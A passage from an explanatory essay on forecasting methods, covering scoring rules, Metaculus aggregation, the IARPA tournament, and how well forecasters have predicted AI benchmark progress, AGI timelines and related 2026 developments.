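The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. For an event with probability q and a forecast of p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, so this rule is proper too. It treats rare events differently from the Brier score. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe it as more sensitive to extreme errors.

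Consider an event with a true chance of 1%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%.

| | Says 1% | Says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.9801 | 0.9980 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |
| Log score if it happens | −4.61 | −6.91 |
| Log score if it does not | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Expected log score (higher is better) | −0.056 | −0.070 |

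Forecasting 0.1% for an event with a 1% probability makes the expected Brier score less than 1% worse, but the expected log score 25% worse. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with serious consequences. But it takes many questions to identify the better forecaster under either rule. Across 100 independent questions like this one, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the person who said 0.1% scores better under both rules.

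Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance scores minus infinity if it happens. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, but some serious estimates fall outside those limits. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progresses slowly.

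### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Metaculus converts the log score into two more readable numbers. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a know-nothing forecast of 50%, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's. If p is the probability a member placed on the actual outcome, and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other members placed on it, Metaculus gives formulas equivalent to these:

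Baseline = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

Peer = 100 × (ln p − ln g)

Suppose five members answer the release question with 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. If a government blocks a release, the member who said 40% gets a Baseline score of −32, because a forecast of 50% would have scored higher. Her Peer score is +87, because the geometric mean of the other four forecasts (the fourth root of their product) was only 17%. If no government blocks one, she gets a Baseline score of +26 and a Peer score of −1.

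The Peer score makes it fairer to compare forecasters who answer questions of different difficulty, but it doesn't measure how accurate the whole group is. Members' Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so the least wrong forecasters can score well even if everyone missed the event. An official who hires forecasters for high Peer scores should also check how often their forecasts were close to the truth.

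Both scores are averages over the life of the question. Members score zero until they make a forecast, and each forecast then counts until they change it. This rewards members for forecasting early and for updating when the news changes.

When a question resolves early, Metaculus counts the days left until its planned closing date as zeros in the average. Without this rule, members could gain an advantage on the release question by entering 99% at the start and lowering it later. The question can resolve yes on any day but no only at the deadline, so the early days would have a large weight only if the event happened early. If the event happens 25 days into a question planned to last 100, a member who said 80% throughout earns a Baseline score of 68 for each of those 25 days and zero for the other 75, so her final score is 17.

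### When prizes reward exaggeration

Proper scores encourage honest forecasts from people who want the best expected score, but tournament entrants may care more about the prize. Since March 2024, Metaculus has added up each entrant's Peer scores across a tournament, squared the total, and divided the prize pool in proportion to the squares. Entrants with a negative total get nothing.

For example, suppose a contest has one question, a prize pool of $10,000 and 100 other entrants, half of whom forecast 20% and half 80%. A new entrant believes the chance is 60%. If she forecasts 60%, her expected Peer score is +24 and her expected prize is about $40. If she forecasts 90%, her expected Peer score falls to −7, but her expected prize rises to about $160. This is because squaring makes a large positive score worth much more than a small one, while the floor at zero means she wins nothing whether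 her score is slightly negative or very negative.

More questions weaken the incentive to exaggerate. Over n independent questions, a forecaster's expected total grows in proportion to n, but the typical swing due to luck grows only with the square root of n. In a long tournament, exaggeration therefore lowers the total by more than luck is likely to restore. Metaculus calls its method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. But 20 questions about AI policy may all depend on the same election or accident, in which case luck matters almost as much as it would with one question. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it finds closely related.

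An earlier Metaculus prize formula had a worse flaw, because it rewarded forecasters for claiming certainty. It scored each tournament forecast by the logarithm of its ratio to the community median, then applied an exponential to each forecaster's total before dividing the money. On a single question, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the prize is proportional to the probability the forecaster placed on the correct outcome. Longer tournaments did not remove the incentive to gamble.

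Prize rules can also discourage updating. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, a snapshot of forecasts on 17 January determined who would share $10,000. Entrants could revise their forecasts for the rest of the year, but this affected only their standing on the site. A snapshot is a fair way to compare people who have the same information, but a policymaker who consults the forecast in September cannot be sure that anyone has kept it up to date.

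### Combining five forecasts

The five forecasts of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% have a mean of 31% and a median of 20%. The mean depends on the value of every forecast, while the median is the middle one. If the highest forecast rose from 80% to 99%, the mean would rise by almost four percentage points and the median would not change.

The third common method takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of the five odds is 0.33, which converts back to 25%. Forecasts near 0% or 100% strongly influence the result. If the lowest forecast fell from 5% to 0.1%, the mean of the probabilities would drop by one point, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 25% to 13% when converted to a probability. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the combined forecast 0%.

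A platform can also give some forecasts more weight. Metaculus numbers the active forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight of e^√n. Suppose the members forecast 10%, 5%, 80%, 20% and 40%, in that order. Slightly more than half the total weight lies above 20%, so weighting raises the median from 20% to 40%. If the platform instead gave triple weight to the two members with the best records, who forecast 10% and 20%, the weighted mean would be 24%.

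As the crowd grows, the recency weights concentrate influence in a smaller share of forecasters. The newest 12 of 100 active forecasts have about half the total weight, as do roughly the newest 55 of 1,700. The current figure can therefore reflect far fewer opinions than the number of forecasters on the question page suggests. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* points out that the weights also depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. A year-old forecast may still be among the most influential on a neglected question.

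An optional last step, "extremising", pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100% by raising its odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the 25% from the geometric mean of odds becomes 16%.

| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 31% |
| Median | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% |
| Median weighted by recency | 40% |
| Mean weighted by record | 24% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 16% |

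An agency that had decided to act at 30% would act under two of these methods and wait under the other four. The methods would give much closer results if the forecasters agreed, so an agency should look at the spread of individual forecasts as well as the combined figure.

The argument for extremising is that people often know different things. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies raising the probability to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all five justify odds of about 69 to 1, or 98.6%. Averaging their forecasts gives only 70%. But if they had all read the same article, 70% would be correct and extremising would make the forecast worse. Members of a public platform read each other's comments and forecasts, so their evidence probably overlaps a lot.

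Extremising can push a forecast of a rare event in the wrong direction. Suppose five people start from a base rate of 5%, and each finds independent evidence that raises the probability to 20%. Their combined evidence would justify a forecast of about 99%. But the usual formula treats 50% as the neutral point, so raising the odds to the power of 1.5 lowers the forecast from 20% to 11%. Anyone who wants to extremise forecasts of rare AI accidents needs to know what base rate the forecasters started from and how much evidence they shared, but platforms seldom record this information.

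### Do better forecasters make a better crowd?

Using only the best forecasters' predictions discards information from everyone else, and a small group's forecasts go stale. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, tested this kind of selection on up to 1,033 yes-or-no questions. It ranked members by their record before each question opened, then compared groups of the top 5 to 30 with the remaining members and with the full crowd. The top five did worse than the remaining members. The top 30 did better than the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no top group clearly beat the full crowd. Removing the members with the worst records also made the combined forecast slightly less accurate.

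These results may reflect the ranking as much as the forecasters. New members started with a slightly negative reputation, so removing the lowest-ranked members may have removed newcomers more than bad forecasters. The elite forecasters in the test also received no pay and had no chance to work together. Scoring covered the whole life of each question, which favours a large crowd that updates often.

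A more complicated formula, the Metaculus Prediction, weighted members by their records and extremised the result. It usually beat the ordinary community prediction in the same analysis, though sometimes only slightly. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports Brier scores of 0.107 for the formula and 0.108 for the community prediction. The site retired the formula in November 2024. Its current headline figure is the recency-weighted median, which leaves out automated forecasters by default. Staff hide this figure when a question opens so that the first few forecasts do not influence later forecasters.

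Other studies disagree about whether complicated methods of combining forecasts beat simple ones. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues found in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (2021) that most of the methods they tested beat the simple mean or median. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues combined repeated forecasts by language models and found that many advanced methods failed to beat the mean. Extremising did help, because the models' forecasts were too close to 50%. The best method therefore depends on the forecasters' habits, which an institution can learn only by scoring many of their past forecasts.

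### What the 2011–2015 tournament found

IARPA's tournament remains the main source of experimental evidence on how to improve a forecasting crowd. Each university team had to submit a probability every day for each open question, and IARPA compared these forecasts with the combined forecast of a control group. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project team, and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the team beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

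The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to receive training or no training, and to work in teams or alone. The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past and to average several estimates of their own. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years.

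In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) estimated that recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them collaborate each improved the project's accuracy by roughly 10%. They credited better statistical methods for combining the forecasts with an improvement of about 35% over a simple average. A 10% improvement might take a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. A calibrated forecaster would score about 0.20 by always saying 72% or 28%, and about 0.18 by always saying 76% or 24%.

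After the first year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. They did very well in the following years, and Tetlock and Gardner report that about 70% of them stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. Luck alone could not produce such consistency. It is harder to say how much of the elite teams' success came from selection, because their members also gained capable teammates and a title to live up to, and the project did not randomly assign ordinary forecasters to the same conditions.

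Metaculus repeats a popular claim that the combined forecasts from this research beat those of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Leech and Yagudin point out that the analysts' figures came from an internal prediction market with apparently little trading. Part of the project's advantage also came from its method of combining forecasts, so the result does not show that its individual forecasters were better than the analysts.

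### Markets compared with scored polls

The project also compared prediction markets with polls that score participants, which work much like a forecasting platform. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two years. The researchers randomly assigned participants to trade in a market or to submit probabilities, either alone or in teams. They ranked traders by earnings and the others by Brier score.

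Market prices were more accurate than a simple mean of the polled forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then extremised the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. The polls' advantage was largest in the early months of long-running questions, when a forecast gives an institution the most time to prepare.

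An institution that has a crowd but no statistical expertise might therefore do better with a market. One that can organise teams and keep records over many questions has good reason to prefer a poll. The traders in the experiment used play money, so it doesn't show how either method would compare with Kalshi or Polymarket. A real-money market on a popular subject can attract professional traders and much larger bets, though few markets on AI policy questions do.

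The tournament's results also cover a limited range of questions. Most concerned international politics and economics, and most resolved between one month and one year after they opened. IARPA looked for questions of moderate difficulty, so events with a chance of 1% or less had little influence on the scores. A question about whether a government will block an AI model within the next six months is much like the tournament's questions. FRI's panel, by contrast, had to look as far ahead as 2034 and predict how governments would respond to models that no one had yet built.

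## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve, though some forecasts were accurate and a few were too high. The evidence comes from a small number of contests and panels, many of them about benchmark scores.

### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks. His group had created one of them, MATH, a set of competition problems. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested recognition of videos and of images altered to mislead the system. Professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, predicted the record on each benchmark for 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.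 Each question had a prize pool of $5,000.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts from a contest with AI progress a year later. When the contest opened, the best system solved 6.9% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Forecasters expected that to reach 12.7% in a year, but it reached 50.3%. On the MMLU benchmark, they expected 57.1%, and the record was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected, and recognition of altered images somewhat more slowly.

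The 50.3% result came out on the day the MATH question resolved. Had it come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. The size of the error therefore depended partly on timing, but the forecasters would have been wrong in either case to give almost no probability to a jump of this kind.

Steinhardt considered whether Hypermind's software had caused the error, since it limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. He had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who worked without that limit. The 2022 MATH result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

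Some forecasters did much better the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked forecasts that he and Metaculus had made in July 2022. The MATH record reached 69.6% by June 2023, which was at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. Metaculus's forecasts were similar and, in his judgement, slightly better. Hypermind's range for MATH included the result, but its range for MMLU was far too low again, even though its forecasters had an extra month of information. Two benchmarks are too few to show much about which group is best, and Steinhardt was assessing his own forecasts alongside the others.

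### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, was a much larger study. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts. Over four stages, they made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

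By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test, and the last row refers to AI systems' gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

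| Observed result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong about AI, but this advantage didn't extend to the full set of 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

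Participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were further off in both cases because they expected faster progress.

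The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median only weakly outperformed the no-change rule, and there was no sign that it outperformed the trend rule.

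The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have missed all four AI results in the table, so its good overall score is no reason for an AI regulator to use it. The trend rule's result is more useful because it suggests that a crowd's forecast should at least come with a simple extrapolation for comparison. Taking the median of a crowd's forecasts helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't remove an error that most of them share.

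The participants also had a warning about AI in an XPT argument, quoted by Steinhardt, that cited his 2022 findings as a reason "to not underestimate future progress". In the first stage, the superforecasters had put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, only slightly above the record published around that time. They later raised their forecasts a good deal, but not by enough.

### A panel that makes new forecasts every month

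FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in the summer of 2025, allows more frequent checks. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and FRI puts the same questions to a sample of the public. Members give probabilities or a range of values for several dates and explain their reasoning. Most of LEAP's questions are about dates well into the future, but some of its forecasts for the end of 2026 were out of date months before then.

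| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (one panel member, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
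| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The forecast in the table is by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares his and other people's forecasts with what happened. He had expected a score of 97% in 2030, and AI systems came within three points of that more than three years early.

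LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark with a small section of hard problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% on that section in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. A reader of FRI's article urged caution about the jump. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one of 15 problems, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two to what those models could already solve. The forecast was still too low, but a gain of two problems is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than a rise from 7% to 33%.

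The time-horizon question concerns the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures length by how long a task would take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. By 8 May, three days before the survey closed, it had risen to 3 hours and 6 minutes because METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was close to the median forecasts with more than seven months of the year left. A further rise of 13% would exceed both the experts' and the superforecasters' medians.

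Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he isn't a neutral judge, because he has taken part in the debate since at least March 2025. But he reports forecasts that held up as well as ones that failed. Three of his own LEAP forecasts were consistent with his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

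Todd also found that the most aggressive forecasts did comparatively well. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Todd suggests that if company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. He worked out this rule afterwards, and many of the leaders' statements were too vague to score.

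### An unsolved problem in mathematics

The widest gap between forecast and outcome may be in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027.

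OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof shows that the smoothness can break down. The company also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

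OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem is probably correct, but nobody has fully validated it. Three days after the claim, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled". In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still called the results "claims" on 4 December.

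OpenAI's proof also relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the official problem allows this, but mathematicians are also interested in the case without a force. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have solved that case too. They did not release a data file that others need to check one of the main steps.

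A second Millennium problem provides firmer evidence. Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's Claude. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked it with several independent programs and certified it the next day (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). No person has yet read the whole proof, and the institute will consider a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians have broadly accepted it.

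Formal recognition of either result is therefore unlikely before late 2028. Whether the Riemann proof settles the survey question also depends on how much human help the wording allows. Even so, the median of 2054 now looks badly wrong. A researcher who gave even odds of a solution by 2054, with the same chance every year, would have put the chance of a solution within two years at about 4.5%. One solution in that time doesn't refute such a forecast, but two of the seven problems may have been solved in the same autumn.

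### Dates for general AI

Forecasters have also changed their minds about when general AI will arrive, though nobody can score these forecasts yet. AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues, who report these figures, point out that asking about the same milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 69-year gap between two such similar milestones in the 2023 survey also suggests that many respondents had no settled view of either.

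Metaculus forecasts for general AI went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. Such a long movement in one direction can indicate bias, because a forecaster who expects to raise the probability of AGI by 2035 when next year's models come out should raise it now. But the same movement could come from two or three real surprises, such as the arrival of capable chatbots, and the history of one forecast isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

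Between 2025 and mid-2026, however, Metaculus's forecast date for "weakly general AI", the milestone that requires success at an Atari game and an SAT exam, moved later. On 26 July 2026, its list of questions showed 23 August 2028. This seems to conflict with the evidence that AI was improving faster than people expected.

The median date may have moved later partly because time has passed without the milestone arriving. If forecasters give it a 20% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, the median date is always about three years away, so each uneventful year moves it a year later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. Forecasters may also doubt that anyone will run the required tests soon. The later date is evidence against the view that timelines are steadily getting shorter, but it is weak evidence about how capable AI will be in 2028.

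LEAP uses a much more demanding definition. It counts AGI as achieved when most of the panel agree that a commercial system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert put the chance at 50% by 2050 and 25% by 2039, which implies overall chances of about 40% and 20%. The superforecasters' median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

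The superforecasters may therefore no longer be the more cautious group. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years before the experts' median date. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they moved about twice as far as the experts towards expecting large effects on society by 2040. A decision-maker who concluded from the XPT that superforecasters always underestimate the speed of AI progress, and so used only the experts' dates, would have had later dates for both questions.

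### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate than the earlier record would suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey about that year's benchmark scores. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on a test of fixing software bugs. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. Their one large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%.

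Respondents had an important advantage on FrontierMath because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best published score from 2% to 24%. They had to forecast only the next 16 points, while Steinhardt's forecasters in 2021 had to anticipate a sudden jump. The two results are compatible if forecasters can predict steady improvement over a year but not sudden changes.

Older forecasts provide some evidence of the opposite bias. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) examines the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. It also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress, and a March 2023 study in which Metaculus's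 Brier scores were worse for a selection of AI questions than for the site overall. The AI questions in that study could have been harder, and a Brier score alone doesn't show whether the forecasts were too fast or too slow.

Forecasters have also done well on the wider economy. Most did not predict large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd, who agreed with them, says none have appeared. This was a fairly easy forecast, because national output and employment usually change slowly. It still matters for policy, because an official who had taken rapid benchmark progress as a sign of imminent mass unemployment would have been wrong, at least so far.

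### Why forecasters were too slow

Many of the failures have a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the four AI results in the XPT were independent, we could multiply the probabilities each group gave them. The product is about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, which would favour trusting the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, could explain all four results. In that case, the four results together provide about as much evidence as one, and favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

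The lower figure is probably much closer to the truth. By June 2023, for instance, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of it with extra training held the record on MATH. The same caution applies to the LEAP results, because advances at a few companies affected the scores, the time horizons and the revenue.

Forecasters underestimated language models in 2021, 2022 and again in 2025, so a single surprise cannot explain the whole record. The later groups could also read about the earlier mistakes. Three periods are a small sample, but they suggest that the errors came partly from a tendency to underestimate progress, not only from bad luck.

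Forecasters probably tend to treat compounding growth as if it were nearly flat. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the figures that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses in its model of AI timelines. Epoch's figures imply that spending on AI training grows by 34% to 91% a year, compared with 6% to 11% for the superforecasters and 6% to 20% for the experts. Over five years, spending would multiply by 1.4 to 1.7 at the superforecasters' rates and by 4 to 26 at Epoch's. Some participants argued that the cost of training had been stable for years and that companies were about to cut budgets.

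LEAP's time-horizon forecasts contain a similar tension. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that pace it would pass eight hours in about September 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, or may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. Otherwise, they extended the trend only when forecasting the next few months.

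Todd gives a related account of his own errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the forecasts turned out too low. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. If a system's score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

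Extrapolating trends can also mislead forecasters, as the MATH scores show. The odds of a correct answer are a convenient scale for such scores because they can keep growing as the percentage approaches 100. Between August 2021 and June 2022, the odds on MATH grew about 14-fold. A forecaster who expected the same growth over the next year would have predicted 93% for June 2023, when the record was 69.6%. Before 2022, there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at other new benchmarks instead. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. That history would have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH, though it would not have produced an accurate point forecast.

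Some of the error also came from missing information, which more forecasting skill would not have supplied. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Other participants were partly forecasting when a company would publish a result it had already achieved.

The benchmarks themselves may also explain why forecasts were too low. Researchers usually write a new test because current systems fail it, and companies then work to improve their scores. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate (the best systems get almost everything right) within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. Forecasts might therefore have been too low for scores but about right for AI's practical effects. A record score also never falls, so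 a forecaster who expects it to stay near its present level can only be wrong by guessing too low.

The economic evidence only partly supports the view that AI exceeded forecasts because test scores were inflated. Inflated scores would not explain why forecasts of revenue and use at work were also too low. The forecasts for GDP and employment were right, which is consistent because AI can far exceed forecasts in the markets it has entered and still be hard to see in national statistics. Annual revenue of $100 billion is extraordinary for two young companies but equals only about a third of one per cent of American output.

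### Correcting for the bias

An agency that knows forecasts have been too low would still have difficulty deciding how much to raise them. In the 2021 contest, the actual odds of a correct answer were about seven times the forecast odds on MATH and 1.6 times on MMLU. The table applies both corrections to three of the median forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reports.

| Benchmark | Original forecast | Odds × 1.6 | Odds × 7 | Result |
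|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 52% | 82% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 71% | 91% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Average error (points) | 11 | 8 | 23 | |

The smaller correction improves the forecasts a little overall but makes the one that was already right less accurate. The larger correction doubles the average error. An agency in early 2025 would have had no good way to choose between them. It would also have had no reason to apply either correction to forecasts of climate technology or GDP, which would have become less accurate if adjusted towards faster change.

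Updating forecasts improves accuracy more reliably. Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts for 2023 were good after the surprise of 2022, as was the FrontierMath forecast after o3. Todd also says that his forecasts became more accurate once he had corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. However, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made predictions in mid-January, and by early March its forecast for the length of software tasks already looked too conservative. An agency that relies on such forecasts should ask for new ones after each major model release, since an annual survey can be out of date within weeks.

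The agency can also check forecasts for consistency. For example, some experts expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double every seven months, but didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks until 2030. When a crowd's long-term forecast is slower than the current trend, the agency can ask forecasters what will cause the slowdown. It can then monitor the causes they name, such as an electricity shortage or a fall in investment. If nobody has a specific reason, the agency should give the trend more weight.

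Forecasts of when AI will reach a given capability have usually been too late, which is a reason to start early on preparations that take years. Suppose a regulator needs three years to set up inspections for models that can reliably complete eight-hour tasks. In 2026, a median forecast of 2030 for such models might suggest that the regulator has a year to spare, but the current trend points to 2027. It should therefore begin now, unless the inspections would be very expensive or easy to speed up later. The same reasoning gives less support to spending heavily on unemployment caused by AI, because forecasts of slow change in employment have held up.

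These corrections apply to measurable progress over a few years and cannot be used to adjust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Choosing the forecasters with the best short-term records would not settle that probability either, because among XPT participants, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks.

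## Estimates of AI catastrophe, and whether policy should use them

Forecasters have put the chance of an AI disaster this century at from a fraction of 1% to more than 90%. Some of the spread comes from different definitions of disaster, but most of it is real disagreement, which months of paid debate have barely reduced.

### The estimates and what they count

Forecasters in the XPT estimated the risk of AI catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, defined as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts from when the tournament closed in October 2022. The domain experts in these figures are the tournament's roughly 30 AI specialists.

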